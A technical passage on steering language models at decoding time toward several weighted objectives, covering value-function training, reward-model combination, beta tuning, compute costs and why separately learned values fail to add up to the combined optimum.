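1. Sample a tree of responses to each training prompt. The base model writes several openings of random length, then several continuations of each, down to a last layer that runs to the end of the response or the token limit. Most first-round trees had four openings, two continuations at each later branch and five layers, which gives up to 64 finished responses. Random lengths expose the value model to prefixes of every length.
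2. Score the finished responses with the reward model, and give each unfinished node the average of its children's values. If one continuation of a prefix leads to rewards of 1 and 3 and another leads to 0 and 2, the continuations are worth 2 and 1 and the prefix is worth 1.5.
3. Fit the value model to these averages by squared error. Carleton and colleagues usually dropped half of the last-layer nodes, which would otherwise dominate the training data.
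4. Guide the base model with the new value model, sample fresh trees from the guided model, and continue training the same value model on them.

Averaging real outcomes avoids the instability of learning from the model's own predictions and is less noisy than using a single outcome. The first round's trees can be reused for every objective because only the scores differ.

From the second round on, the developer can subtract a KL penalty from each finished response's reward, which makes the loss for a prefix

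(V_i(x, y_1 … y_t) − average over sampled completions y of [r_i(x, y) − zeta × log(π(y | x) / p0(y | x))])²

Here π is the guided model that wrote the response, and zeta sets the size of the penalty. The two-token example shows what the penalty is for. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with A or B, and beta is 0.2:

| Score used for guidance | After A | After B | Resulting preference |
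| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-policy value | 0.02 | 1 | B, by 134 to 1 |
| Average reward of the guided model, no penalty | 1.99 | 1 | A, by 142 to 1 |
| Average reward of the guided model, minus 0.2 × the log-ratio for the last token | 1.08 | 1 | A, by 1.5 to 1 |

The soft value, in the bottom row, gives the exact answer. Refitting without the penalty overcorrects because it counts the high reward after A but not the penalty for steering the base model to an ending it hardly ever writes.

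MAVIS applies the penalty loosely. The log-ratio in its loss covers the whole response, including the tokens before the prefix, whereas a soft value penalizes only the tokens still to come. Zeta was at most a fifth of beta in every trained model except one, where it was 72%. The resulting values should therefore tend towards the middle row.

### The improvement theorem and its setting

Carleton and colleagues prove that repeated refitting never makes the guided policy worse, in a general decision process. In state s the policy π chooses an action a, and its values satisfy

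V^π(s) = average over a drawn from π of [Q^π(s, a) − beta × log(π(a | s) / p0(a | s))]

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V^π over the next state

The discount γ, strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The first policy is p0, and each update replaces the current policy π with one proportional to p0(a | s) × exp(Q^π(s, a) / beta). By the theorem, Q for the new policy is at least as high as Q for the old one for every state and action, with equality only if the policy has stopped changing.

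The proof has two steps. First, the new policy is the best choice at every state if the old policy acts afterwards, so following the new policy for one step and then the old one has a value of at least V^π(s). Second, substituting this inequality repeatedly into the definition of Q replaces the old policy with the new one at every later step, and the discount makes the remainder go to zero.

The theorem assumes an infinite-horizon discounted process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, exact values everywhere, and a p0 that gives every action nonzero probability. If the values converge to the optimum, the policy does too, but the theorem does not prove that the values converge to it.

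Text generation differs in that responses end, rewards are not discounted, and a neural network estimates the values from samples. The finite length matters least. With exact, fully penalized values and responses of at most T tokens, the first update makes the choice of the last token optimal, the second makes the last two choices optimal, and T updates make the whole response optimal. MAVIS used one to four rounds of value training for responses of up to 512 tokens, so it relies on the first few rounds to produce most of the gain.

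Exactness is the harder condition to meet. In the example, when base-policy values guide sampling at beta = 0.2, only one response in 135 starts with A, so the next round of samples contains almost no evidence that A was undervalued. Lowering beta gradually, as Carleton and colleagues recommend, reduces this risk because early rounds still sample the tokens that the first values undervalue.

### How many rounds help

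Carleton and colleagues plotted the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama-2 7B after each round of training and report that repeated rounds expand it, but they give no figures for the size of each gain. They also lowered beta for helpfulness from 1/6 to 1/10 over the four rounds, so some of the expansion may come from stronger guidance. The final helpfulness model had a KL divergence of 18.6 from the base model, well above the 10 at which Mudgal and colleagues saw overfitting.

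The stopping rule is a larger problem. Carleton and colleagues added rounds until the guided model's average reward on the test prompts beat the baselines' at a similar or lower KL divergence, so their favourable comparisons with other methods are partly a result of this rule.

Iterative value refinement, a separate method from *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), gets better figures. It also retrains one value model on text from the guided model, but it samples four separate responses per prompt and trains the model to predict, from each prefix, the reward of the response that prefix came from, as CD-FUDGE does. It subtracts no KL penalty from the rewards. Most prefixes longer than a few tokens occur in only one of the four responses, so the targets are noisier than MAVIS's averages, but sampling takes much less compute. A fifth response per prompt added little.

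On dialogues with Llama-3 8B, guided by a value model with one billion parameters, the average reward was 2.82 after one round of value training and 3.15 after three, with most of the gain coming in the second round. On summaries, the unguided model's reward was 3.2, and guidance raised it to 4.25 after one round but only to 4.3 after two. These tests used a beam search over blocks of tokens that ignores the KL penalty, so they do not show how much of the extra reward came from drifting further from the base model. In a separate test that traced reward against KL divergence, the full method earned a higher reward than single-round values at every level of divergence. Liu and colleagues report that the full method takes eight times as much training computation as single-round value training and half as much as DPO.

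Two rounds therefore look like a sensible default for small open models. Neither set of results suggests that the values are close to soft values when the gains level off. Liu and colleagues point out that guidance only chooses among the base model's likely tokens, so gains can also level off because guidance cannot reach the remaining good responses.

### Choosing between values and autoregressive reward models

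The choice between an autoregressive reward model and a value function often depends on the available labels. If only preference pairs are available, an autoregressive reward model takes fewer steps to train, because a value function would first need a reward model and then samples from the base model. Value functions suit objectives that come as a score or a rule. Mudgal and colleagues used response length as a reward, which needs no human labels. Han and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 to use a home-search tool, with success or failure on 8,000 queries as the reward, although they could access the model only through OpenAI's API. With one worked example in the prompt, guidance from a one-billion-parameter value model raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%.

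Values are specific to a base model, so in principle a new base model needs new ones, but in practice this is not always necessary. Liu and colleagues trained a value function on text from a 3B model and used it to guide 1B and 8B models from the same Llama 3 family, with gains about as large as on the 3B model. Mudgal and colleagues reused a scoring model with a larger PaLM 2 model without retraining it.

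The range of the rewards matters when a developer combines objectives. A value function keeps its reward's units, so a weight of 0.5 means half of that reward, and the developer can see and correct a mismatch between scales. In one experiment, Carleton and colleagues doubled the faithfulness reward before training to bring its variance closer to that of the summary quality reward. The scale of a GenARM score is harder to determine because it depends on beta_r and on how far training has gone. However, a wide reward range makes a value function less accurate because the single outcomes it learns from are noisier.

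Autoregressive reward models take less computation to run, because a value model with a single output must evaluate every candidate token separately. MAVIS scores 40 candidates with TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, so each objective takes roughly six times the arithmetic of one pass through a 7B reward model. The evaluations can run in parallel, and Carleton and colleagues compressed three value models into one with three outputs, with some loss of accuracy.

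Giving the value model one output per vocabulary token, as in CD-Q, would remove the difference. Han and colleagues tried this on Llama-2 7B and found that tokens that seldom appear in the training data received arbitrary values. Restricting guidance to the base model's most likely tokens helped, as did splitting each score into a shared value and a per-token advantage, but no version matched the single-output model.

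## Combining the scores to choose the next token

Autoregressive reward models and prefix value functions use the same decoding loop and differ only in how the program gets each candidate's score. To choose each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the frozen base model on the prompt and the response so far, which gives a probability p0 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It runs each objective's scoring model to get a score for each candidate token.
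3. It multiplies each score by w_i / beta and adds the results to the candidate's base log-probability.
4. It exponentiates the totals and divides them by their sum, the token-level normaliser, to get probabilities.
5. It draws a token, appends it to the response and starts again.

With autoregressive reward models, the probability of the next token y_t is proportional to

p0(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1) × q_1(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1)^(w_1 / beta) × … × q_k(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1)^(w_k / beta)

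Xu and colleagues adapted this rule from earlier work on generating text from several language models at once. With value functions, the probability is proportional to

p0(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1) × exp((w_1 V_1(x, y_1 … y_t) + … + w_k V_k(x, y_1 … y_t)) / beta)

and the program usually computes it only for the base model's most likely tokens. The weights enter only in step 3, so a server can process requests with different weights in one batch.

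### One step by hand

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the vocabulary has only three possible first words. "Call" leads to calling a locksmith, "Check" to checking the other doors, and "Slide" to sliding a wire past the window. With autoregressive reward models and beta = 1, the probabilities are:

| Next token | Base model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Result, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Result, helpfulness only | Result, harmlessness only |
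| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.345 | 0.641 |
| Check | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.310 | 0.308 |
| Slide | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.345 | 0.051 |

With equal weights, the product for "Call" is 0.5 × 0.2^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 0.158. The products for the other two tokens are 0.104 and 0.045. All three sum to 0.307, so the normalised probability of "Call" is 0.158 / 0.307 = 0.515. With all the weight on helpfulness, "Call" and "Slide" tie, because the base model's probability for "Call" is 2.5 times its probability for "Slide", and the helpfulness model's score for "Slide" is 2.5 times its score for "Call".

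The equal-weight result is close to the base model's probabilities because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores for "Call" and "Slide" conflict and partly cancel. The KL divergence from the base model at this step is 0.07 with helpfulness alone, 0.10 with harmlessness alone, and only 0.01 with equal weights. Beta is 1 in all three cases, but the guidance is much weaker when the conflicting objectives are combined.

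### Scores on different scales

Equal weights don't give objectives equal influence. In the example, the helpfulness model separates "Call" from "Slide" by a factor of 2.5, and the harmlessness model separates them by a factor of 5. The harmlessness model therefore has more influence at equal weights, and the probability of "Slide" falls from 0.2 to 0.146. The two effects would cancel at a helpfulness weight of about 0.64.

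Xu and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the weights while keeping

w_helpful / beta + 0.2 × w_harmless / beta = 1

so that one unit of helpfulness trades against five units of harmlessness. At the midpoint the coefficients are 0.5 and 2.5. They give no reason for the 0.2, and their training settings point the other way, since the much lower beta_r for harmlessness should spread those scores further apart and call for a smaller coefficient. A developer therefore can't read the right scale off the training settings and has to measure it.

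One way to put objectives on a common scale is to rescale the rewards before training, as Carleton and colleagues did for summary quality and faithfulness.

A developer can also rescale the scores of a finished model by sampling responses from the base model, recording each scoring model's scores for the likely candidates at every position, and dividing each objective's scores by their typical standard deviation across candidates. The divisor is fixed for each objective, so it only changes the units of the weights. Recomputing the standard deviation at every token would be riskier, because where all the candidates are equally harmless, it would magnify the harmlessness model's noise until it counted as much as a real difference. Subtracting the average score has no effect, since a constant added to every candidate's score cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

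A third option is to match the effects of the objectives. The developer steers by each objective alone, finds the strength at which the text reaches a chosen KL divergence from the base model, and uses those strengths as units. Single-objective tests on Llama-2 7B by Carleton and colleagues show how much the strengths can differ. A beta of 1/10 for helpfulness gave a KL divergence of 18.6, 1/7 for harmlessness gave 4.7, and 1/13 for humour gave 3.8.

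### Choosing beta

Measuring the KL divergence takes almost no extra computation, because the program already has both probabilities for every token it draws. It sums the log of their ratio over the tokens of each response, then averages the sums across responses. Carleton and colleagues did this with three responses to each of 100 prompts. A developer can start with weak guidance and lower beta in steps, recording at each step the reward for each objective, the KL divergence and the verdict of a judge not used for steering.

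The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so any limit on it depends on response length. A drift of 0.08 per token gives a KL of about 10 over 128 tokens and about 41 over 512 tokens. Mudgal and colleagues saw overfitting at a KL of about 10. Carleton and colleagues measured values from 18 to 40 in a test with responses of up to 512 tokens, which are not necessarily higher per token than a value of 10 on short answers.

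The best beta also depends on the weights. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama-2 7B, Carleton and colleagues used these settings:

| Helpfulness weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1/12 | 1/10 |

Guidance was strongest in the middle of the front, where the objectives would cancel each other most, although this was not the stated reason. With Alpaca-7B, the guidance strength, beta, rose about threefold, from about 0.31 for harmlessness alone to 1 for helpfulness alone. This weakens the claim that a user can pick any weights without further tuning, because new weights may need a new beta. The problem was smaller with Llama-2 13B, where each pair of objectives used a single beta for all the mixed weights.

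The most obvious sign that guidance is too strong is broken text, such as the gibberish ARGS produced on long answers at its usual setting. Another is a steering reward that keeps rising while an independent judge's scores fall. When Hu and colleagues guided every token, lowering beta did not reliably help, and it made Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B significantly worse on general instructions.

It is important to judge every objective, including those the guidance seems unlikely to harm. In another test by Hu and colleagues, ARGS raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on harmful requests from −6.5 to −3.5 but lowered its score on general instructions from 1.8 to −9.6. Transfer-Q also raised the first score and lowered the second. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have counted both methods as improvements.

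### Scoring the whole vocabulary or only the top candidates

An autoregressive reward model can score the whole vocabulary without extra computation, but strong guidance can promote tokens that have very low probability under the base model. Xu and colleagues use harmlessness coefficients up to 5. At 5, a token with ten times the probability of another under the harmlessness model gains a factor of 10 to the power 5, or 100,000, relative to that other token. Keeping only the base model's likely tokens before adding the scores removes this risk.

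With a single-output value function, the program has to limit the candidate tokens. Carleton and colleagues used the 40 most likely tokens in all their experiments. With fewer candidates, the program may discard every good token when the base model assigns them all low probability. With more, it takes longer and is more likely to include an odd token that the value model overrates because its training data contained nothing similar.

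Developers must also decide how to treat tokens outside the candidate list. Carleton and colleagues give them zero probability. Han and colleagues keep them and assign each one the average value of the scored candidates. Suppose the base model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.1. The first candidate has a helpfulness value of 2 and a harmlessness value of 0, and the second has 1 and 5. Weighting the two objectives equally gives the candidates combined values of 1 and 3, which average 2. At beta = 1, Han and colleagues' rule gives the candidates probabilities of 0.19 and 0.72 and leaves 0.09 for the rest. Carleton and colleagues' rule gives the candidates 0.21 and 0.79.

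Dropping tokens increases the KL divergence from the base model even before any guidance. If the kept tokens hold 95% of the base model's probability at a step, the KL divergence at that step is at least −log 0.95 ≈ 0.0513. If this happened at every step, truncation alone would bring the KL divergence of a 128-token response to about 6.6. Carleton and colleagues found that keeping fewer tokens sometimes raises the reward but significantly increases the KL divergence.

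The base model and the scoring models also need to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An autoregressive reward model needs this because its outputs must line up with the base model's vocabulary. Carleton and colleagues state the same requirement for their value functions. A value function could in principle split the candidate text again with its own tokenizer, but adding a few letters can change how the previous word divides into tokens, so the value function would have to repeat some of its earlier computation.

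### Guiding blocks of tokens

Mudgal and colleagues also tested a coarser method, blockwise best-of-K. The base model writes several alternative continuations of fixed length, and the program keeps the one with the highest prefix value, repeating this until a chosen continuation ends the response. With several objectives, the program compares the weighted sums of the values. The rule has no beta, so the strength of the guidance depends on the number of continuations, n, and the length of each block. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n per block, which is 0.96 for six continuations. A response of 128 tokens in blocks of 32 therefore has a KL of at most 3.8.

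In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model and response length as the reward, using a value function trained with CD-Q to choose among six continuations per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding each token helped little. Blockwise guidance improved results substantially but did not match best-of-K on complete responses.

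Shorter blocks generally gave worse trade-offs, and Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because those would lose the savings over best-of-K. A single token may seldom change the expected reward by more than the value function's error, which would explain why longer blocks work better.

They also combined two objectives this way. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer, so they added a length score with a negative weight. This kept responses at their original length, but the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness fell. They trained the two scoring models once and changed only how they combined the scores.

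A user sees text after each block instead of waiting for several complete responses, but the base model still has to write every continuation, which can take far more compute than the scoring when the base model is large. Starting from a partly aligned model reduces the number of continuations needed. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a DPO model with eight continuations per block roughly matched the original model with 32, at the same total KL divergence of about 5.

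### Guiding only at uncertain tokens

Hu and colleagues' sparse junction steering leaves most tokens to the base model. At each step, the program computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities:

H = −(the sum over tokens z of p0(z | x, y_1 … y_t−1) × log p0(z | x, y_1 … y_t−1))

Entropy is high when several tokens are about equally likely and near zero when one is almost certain. The program adds the value scores only if the entropy H exceeds a threshold. Thresholds around 1.0 worked best. In the locked-car example, the base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03 with natural logarithms, so the program would add the value scores. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, so the program would use only the base model's probabilities.

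Hu and colleagues compared this entropy rule with guiding random tokens, guiding only the first tokens of a response, and guiding tokens where the model's attention reaches far back in the text. The entropy rule worked best at almost every proportion of guided tokens. Guiding the first tokens was competitive for harmful requests when only a small proportion of tokens was guided, but did worse on general instructions.

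Results usually peaked when the program guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. Guiding about 20% matched choosing the best of eight complete responses in most settings, with roughly a quarter of the computation. Combining sparse guidance with best-of-N reached the same quality as best-of-N alone with between a third and a sixth of the base-model passes. These experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and scored responses mainly with reward models.

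Skipping guidance on a token matters little if the base model is confident and the guidance is mild. If the base model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other token's score is higher by 1, guidance at beta = 1 lowers the 0.99 only to 0.97. If both tokens start at 0.5, the same scores lower the first to 0.27. Skipping matters more when guidance is strong. At beta = 0.2, guidance would lower the 0.99 to 0.40. Skipping that token protects fluent text from errors in the value function, and Hu and colleagues found that sparse guidance allows a smaller beta. But it also lets the base model continue when it is confidently writing something harmful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later in the response.

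The best threshold was about the same for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, though harmful prompts led to more guidance because the base model was less certain about its answers. The similar thresholds suggest that one threshold could work for a weighted combination of objectives, but Hu and colleagues steered by one objective at a time.

### Model calls and speed

The table shows how many tokens the models process for each token of the final response, assuming that each model stores its earlier computations and processes only new tokens. The number of objectives is k, the number of candidates is m, the proportion of guided tokens is f, and the number of alternative continuations or complete responses is n.

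| Method | Base model | All scoring models together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregressive reward models | 1 | k |
| Value functions with one output per vocabulary token | 1 | k |
| Value functions scoring m candidates | 1 | k × m |
| The same, guiding a proportion f of tokens | 1 | k × (f × m + 1 − f) |
| Blockwise guidance | n | k × n |
| Best-of-n complete responses | n | k × n |

With three objectives and 40 candidates, single-output value functions require 120 evaluations per token, while autoregressive reward models require three. Guiding only 20% of tokens reduces the 120 to an average of about 26. The value functions must still process unguided tokens to score later candidates correctly. Autoregressive reward models must also process every token, so sparse guidance saves them almost no arithmetic.

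The size of the models matters as much as their number. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, a 7B base model with one TinyLlama value function and 40 candidates needs about 51 units of computation per token, where one unit is a pass through a billion parameters. This is about as much as writing six complete responses and scoring them with a reward model the size of TinyLlama. With three such value functions the total is about 139 units, and with three 7B autoregressive reward models instead it is 28. With a 70B base model, three 7B reward models add only 30% to the computation for unguided text.

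Waiting time depends on how much of this work runs in parallel. Small scoring models can share a GPU or run on separate ones at the same time. When generating several responses at once, Carleton and colleagues append all the candidates for a response to a single sequence and block them from influencing one another, so that the value model can score them together. They found that this did not speed up the generation of single responses.

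Xu and colleagues timed four methods as they wrote 128 tokens on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, with a 7B base model and a single 7B reward model:

| Method | Seconds for 128 tokens | Milliseconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenARM | 7.28 | 57 |
| ARGS | 7.74 | 60 |
| CARDS | 87.09 | 680 |
| Transfer-Q | 130.53 | 1,020 |

Although ARGS scores ten candidates per token, it was only 6% slower than GenARM, probably because the GPU processes the candidates together. CARDS and Transfer-Q were 12 and 18 times slower than GenARM because they repeatedly generate and discard text. These timings are for one objective, and each additional objective adds a pass through another reward model.

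## Why separately learned values do not add up to the combined optimum

The formula for p_w correctly adds the weighted rewards of a finished response. The decoding loop does the same addition with scores for unfinished text, and the result generally differs from p_w even if every scoring model is perfect. The exact score for a candidate token is the soft value of the combined reward, which depends on which rewards occur together in the same completion. A scoring model trained on one objective does not capture how its reward occurs with the others.

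### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens. The base model starts with a or b, each with probability 0.5, and then picks one of two endings, again with probability 0.5 each. The weights are 0.5 each and beta is 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, first ending | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a, second ending | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b, first ending | 2 | 2 | 2 |
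| b, second ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opening a might lead to either dangerous instructions or a flat refusal, and opening b might lead to either a safe solution or risky advice that solves nothing.

The exact rule averages exp(weighted reward / beta) over the endings. The average is e, or 2.718, after a, and (e² + 1) / 2, or 4.195, after b. The combined soft values are the logarithms of these numbers, 1 and 1.434. Under the optimum p_w, the first token is therefore b with probability 4.195 / (2.718 + 4.195) = 0.607. The optimum favours b because guidance also acts on the second token and, after b, can steer towards the ending worth 2, whereas both endings after a are worth 1.

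Neither objective alone gives a reason to prefer b. Helpfulness and harmlessness are each 2 or 0 with equal probability, both after a and after b. Anything computed from one reward alone is therefore the same after a and b, including the base-policy value (1) and the soft value (1.434). A rule that combines such numbers, by a weighted sum or any other formula, has to choose a and b equally often. Learning the whole distribution of each reward, as Zhou and colleagues do for a single objective, would not help, because only the joint distribution differs. The two rewards are always opposite after a and always equal after b.

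The cost of the error depends on beta:

| Beta | Probability of b under p_w | Probability of b from separate scores | Loss in the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.965 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column shows how far the average weighted reward, minus beta times the KL divergence, falls below its maximum. It assumes correct probabilities for the second token, which exact value functions provide. At beta = 0.25, the average weighted reward is 1.96 at the optimum and 1.50 with the separate scores.

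### Base-policy values add up to a different quantity

Let s be the prompt plus the text so far, including the candidate token, and let E0 be the average over the base model's completions of s. Base-policy values are averages, so they add:

w_1 V_1(s) + … + w_k V_k(s) = E0[w_1 r_1 + … + w_k r_k]

This holds for any weights and however strongly the rewards are correlated. Mudgal and colleagues say that combining prefix scorers during generation effectively solves a multi-objective problem without additional training. That is correct for their token-level objective, which does not account for guidance applied to later tokens.

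*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general version of this result. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its values for several rewards can be added. But the optimal policy changes with the weights.

The difference between the sum and the combined soft value can be approximated in a few steps. Let R be the weighted reward of a completion and m its average under the base model, which is the sum above. Then

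E0[exp(R / beta)] = exp(m / beta) × E0[exp((R − m) / beta)]

For a small number u, exp(u) is close to 1 + u + u²/2. Setting u = (R − m) / beta and averaging removes the middle term, because R − m averages zero, and leaves 1 + Var(R) / (2 beta²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by beta gives

combined soft value ≈ m + Var(w_1 r_1 + … + w_k r_k) / (2 beta)

The variance is the part that the sum of base-policy values lacks. For two objectives it is

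w_1² Var(r_1) + w_2² Var(r_2) + 2 w_1 w_2 Cov(r_1, r_2)

A developer could estimate Var(r_1) and Var(r_2) by training a second model for each objective. Estimating the covariance requires both rewards for the same completions, so separate training cannot provide it. Three objectives have three pairwise covariances, and ten have 45.

In the example, each reward has variance 1 after either opening. Their covariance is −1 after a and +1 after b, so the variance of the weighted reward is 0 after a and 1 after b. The approximation gives combined soft values of 1 after a and 1.5 after b, while the exact values are 1 and 1.434.

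The approximation fails when guidance is strong. At beta = 0.25 it gives a value of 3 after b, when the exact value is 1.83 and the highest possible reward is 2. Higher-order terms matter there, but they also depend on the joint distribution.

### Soft values add up to too much

The optimum requires soft values, but learning each objective's soft value, S_i(s) = beta × log E0[exp(r_i / beta)], and adding them usually gives too high a total.

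The reason is Hölder's inequality. If X and Y are positive random quantities and w_1 and w_2 are non-negative and sum to 1, then

E0[X^w_1 × Y^w_2] ≤ E0[X]^w_1 × E0[Y]^w_2

Substituting exp(r_1 / beta) for X and exp(r_2 / beta) for Y, then taking logarithms and multiplying by beta, gives

combined soft value ≤ w_1 S_1(s) + w_2 S_2(s)

The same argument works for any number of objectives. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues prove this bound for general decision processes with discounted rewards in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where it is one case of a broader theory of combining solved tasks. They credit the original result to Haarnoja and colleagues.

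The weights must sum to 1. Adamczyk and colleagues write that the inequality extends to larger totals, but a single objective with a weight of 2 is a counterexample. If its reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability and beta is 1, the soft value of the doubled reward is 3.33, while twice the original soft value is 2.87. For weights that sum to W, the inequality holds if the separate soft values use beta / W instead of beta.

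When all the weights are positive, the two sides are equal only if the difference between any two rewards is the same for every completion the base model could write after s. Equality also holds when one objective has all the weight. The approximate size of the gap for two objectives makes the condition easier to see:

w_1 S_1(s) + w_2 S_2(s) − combined soft value ≈ w_1 w_2 Var(r_1 − r_2) / (2 beta)

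The gap is large when some completions are much better on one objective and others are much better on the other. After b, the two rewards are always equal, so the sum of 1.434 is exact. After a, the rewards differ by 2 or −2, and the sum is 0.434 too high because each soft value gives most of its weight to the ending that is best for its own objective, while a response can have only one of those endings.

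Decoding can still be correct when the sum of the separate values differs from the combined optimum, provided the gap is the same for every candidate token, because normalising the probabilities cancels it. In the example, the gap is 0.434 for one candidate and 0 for the other, so it does not cancel.

Base-policy values and soft values err in opposite directions. If two objectives have equal weights, the same variance v, and correlation c among the completions of s, the sums exceed the average weighted reward by approximately these amounts:

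| Quantity | Amount above the average weighted reward |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of base-policy values | 0 |
| Combined soft value | (1 + c) × v / (4 beta) |
| Sum of separate soft values | v / (2 beta) |

The sum of base-policy values is right when the objectives conflict completely (c = −1), and the sum of soft values is right when they agree completely (c = 1). When the objectives are uncorrelated, the base-policy sum is too low by about as much as the soft sum is too high. A developer combining conflicting objectives might therefore do better with base-policy values than with perfectly learned soft values. But the correlation may differ between candidate tokens within one response, as it does between a and b.

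Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the loss from acting on the sum. For text, their argument implies that the loss is at most the gap summed over the prefixes of a response, averaged over responses that the guided model writes. In the example, the bound at beta = 1 is 0.5 × 0.434 = 0.217, and the actual loss is 0.023. At beta = 0.25, the bound is 0.41 and the loss is 0.25. The bound is loose partly because it counts gaps that cancel between candidates.

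### Normalising token by token

Autoregressive reward models still have this problem because dividing by a normaliser at every token introduces an error, even though the weighted sum of their log-probabilities for a whole response is the correct weighted reward.

If N_t is the token-level normaliser for token t, the guided model's probability of a response of T tokens is

p0(y | x) × q_1(y | x)^(w_1 / beta) × … × q_k(y | x)^(w_k / beta) / (N_1 × N_2 × … × N_T)

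The numerator is proportional to p_w(y | x). The denominator is the product of the normalisers, and it can differ between responses because each normaliser depends on the tokens before it. The output follows p_w exactly only if the denominator is the same for every response. Otherwise, openings that lead to small normalisers get too much probability.

In the example, a perfectly trained helpfulness model gives each opening a probability of 0.5. After a, it gives the first ending 0.881 and the second 0.119, and the harmlessness model gives them 0.119 and 0.881. After b, both models give the endings 0.881 and 0.119. At beta = 1 with equal weights, the second-token normalisers are

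after a: 0.5 × (0.881 × 0.119)^0.5 + 0.5 × (0.119 × 0.881)^0.5 = 0.324

after b: 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.5

GenARM's rule gives a and b equal probability at the first token. The exact rule would multiply each by the normaliser that follows it, which favours b by 0.5 / 0.324 = 1.543 to 1, or a probability of 0.607. The whole-response probabilities are:

| Response | Rewards | Under p_w | Under token-by-token guidance |
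| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, first ending | (2, 0) | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| a, second ending | (0, 2) | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| b, first ending | (2, 2) | 0.534 | 0.440 |
| b, second ending | (0, 0) | 0.072 | 0.060 |

The earlier error, in which q counts completions regardless of how likely the base model is to write them, does not arise here because the base model gives all four responses the same probability. GenARM's output matches p_w exactly when all the weight is on either objective, and it is wrong only when the two are mixed. Policy mixing has the same flaw because it also multiplies next-token probabilities and normalises at every token.

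The normaliser and the gap in Hölder's inequality measure the same thing. Let p_i be the optimal guided model for objective i alone. Then

gap at s = −beta × log(sum over completions y of p_1(y | s)^w_1 × … × p_k(y | s)^w_k)

The sum measures overlap. It is 1 if the separately optimal models would all finish the text the same way and close to 0 if they would write entirely different things. After *a* it is 0.648, so the gap is −log 0.648 = 0.434. After *b* it is 1, so there is no gap.

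### Exact and inexact combinations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem before anyone steered language models this way. They wanted an agent trained on several tasks to solve a combination of them without more training.

van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, identify a combination that is exact. Their theorem needs two conditions. Each action must have a predictable result, and the tasks' rewards may differ only at the end. Text generation meets both, because appending a token always produces the same text and the reward comes with the last token. If the combined reward is

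r = beta × log(w_1 × exp(r_1 / beta) + … + w_k × exp(r_k / beta))

then its soft value is

beta × log(w_1 × exp(S_1(s) / beta) + … + w_k × exp(S_k(s) / beta))

The result is exact because the exponentials are added before the logarithm, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A weighted sum of rewards multiplies the exponentials instead, so averaging each one separately and then multiplying the averages generally gives a different value.

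Van Niekerk and colleagues interpret the exact combination as "or", meaning that the agent succeeds by achieving either goal. In the a/b example at beta = 1, this reward has a soft value of 1.434 after either a or b, so choosing them equally often is correct. The separate values are enough for a user who would be happy with either helpfulness or harmlessness, but few users want that from an assistant. The weights also lose influence as guidance strengthens. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 create a difference of 2.2 reward points between the objectives at beta = 1, but only 0.22 at beta = 0.1. As beta approaches zero, the combined value approaches the larger of the separate values, whatever the weights.

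Van Niekerk and colleagues average separately learned values to approximate the values for satisfying all the goals at once ("and"). They tested this in a simple video game where an agent collects squares and circles of three colours, earning 1 for the correct object and losing 0.1 for each step. They trained one network to collect blue objects and another to collect squares, then averaged the two networks' values to collect the blue square. The result was a good approximation, but the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares, which satisfy only one of the two goals.

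Hunt and colleagues derived the exact correction for a weighted sum of the separate tasks' optimal values. They subtract a term that accumulates the divergence between the separately optimal policies over all future steps. They call the uncorrected sum "optimistic" because it treats the best return on each task as achievable at the same time. For text, where there is no discounting, the correction is the gap defined above.

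Their experiments show when the omission matters. In an 8-by-8 grid, they combined tasks with equal weights:

- When one task rewarded moving left and the other moving up, the plain sum worked well, because a diagonal path served both.
- When one task rewarded moving left and the other moving right, the agent failed to commit to either direction.
- In a task they called "tricky", one corner had separate places worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another corner had a place worth (0.75, 0.75). The second corner was better at equal weights, but the plain sum performed poorly.

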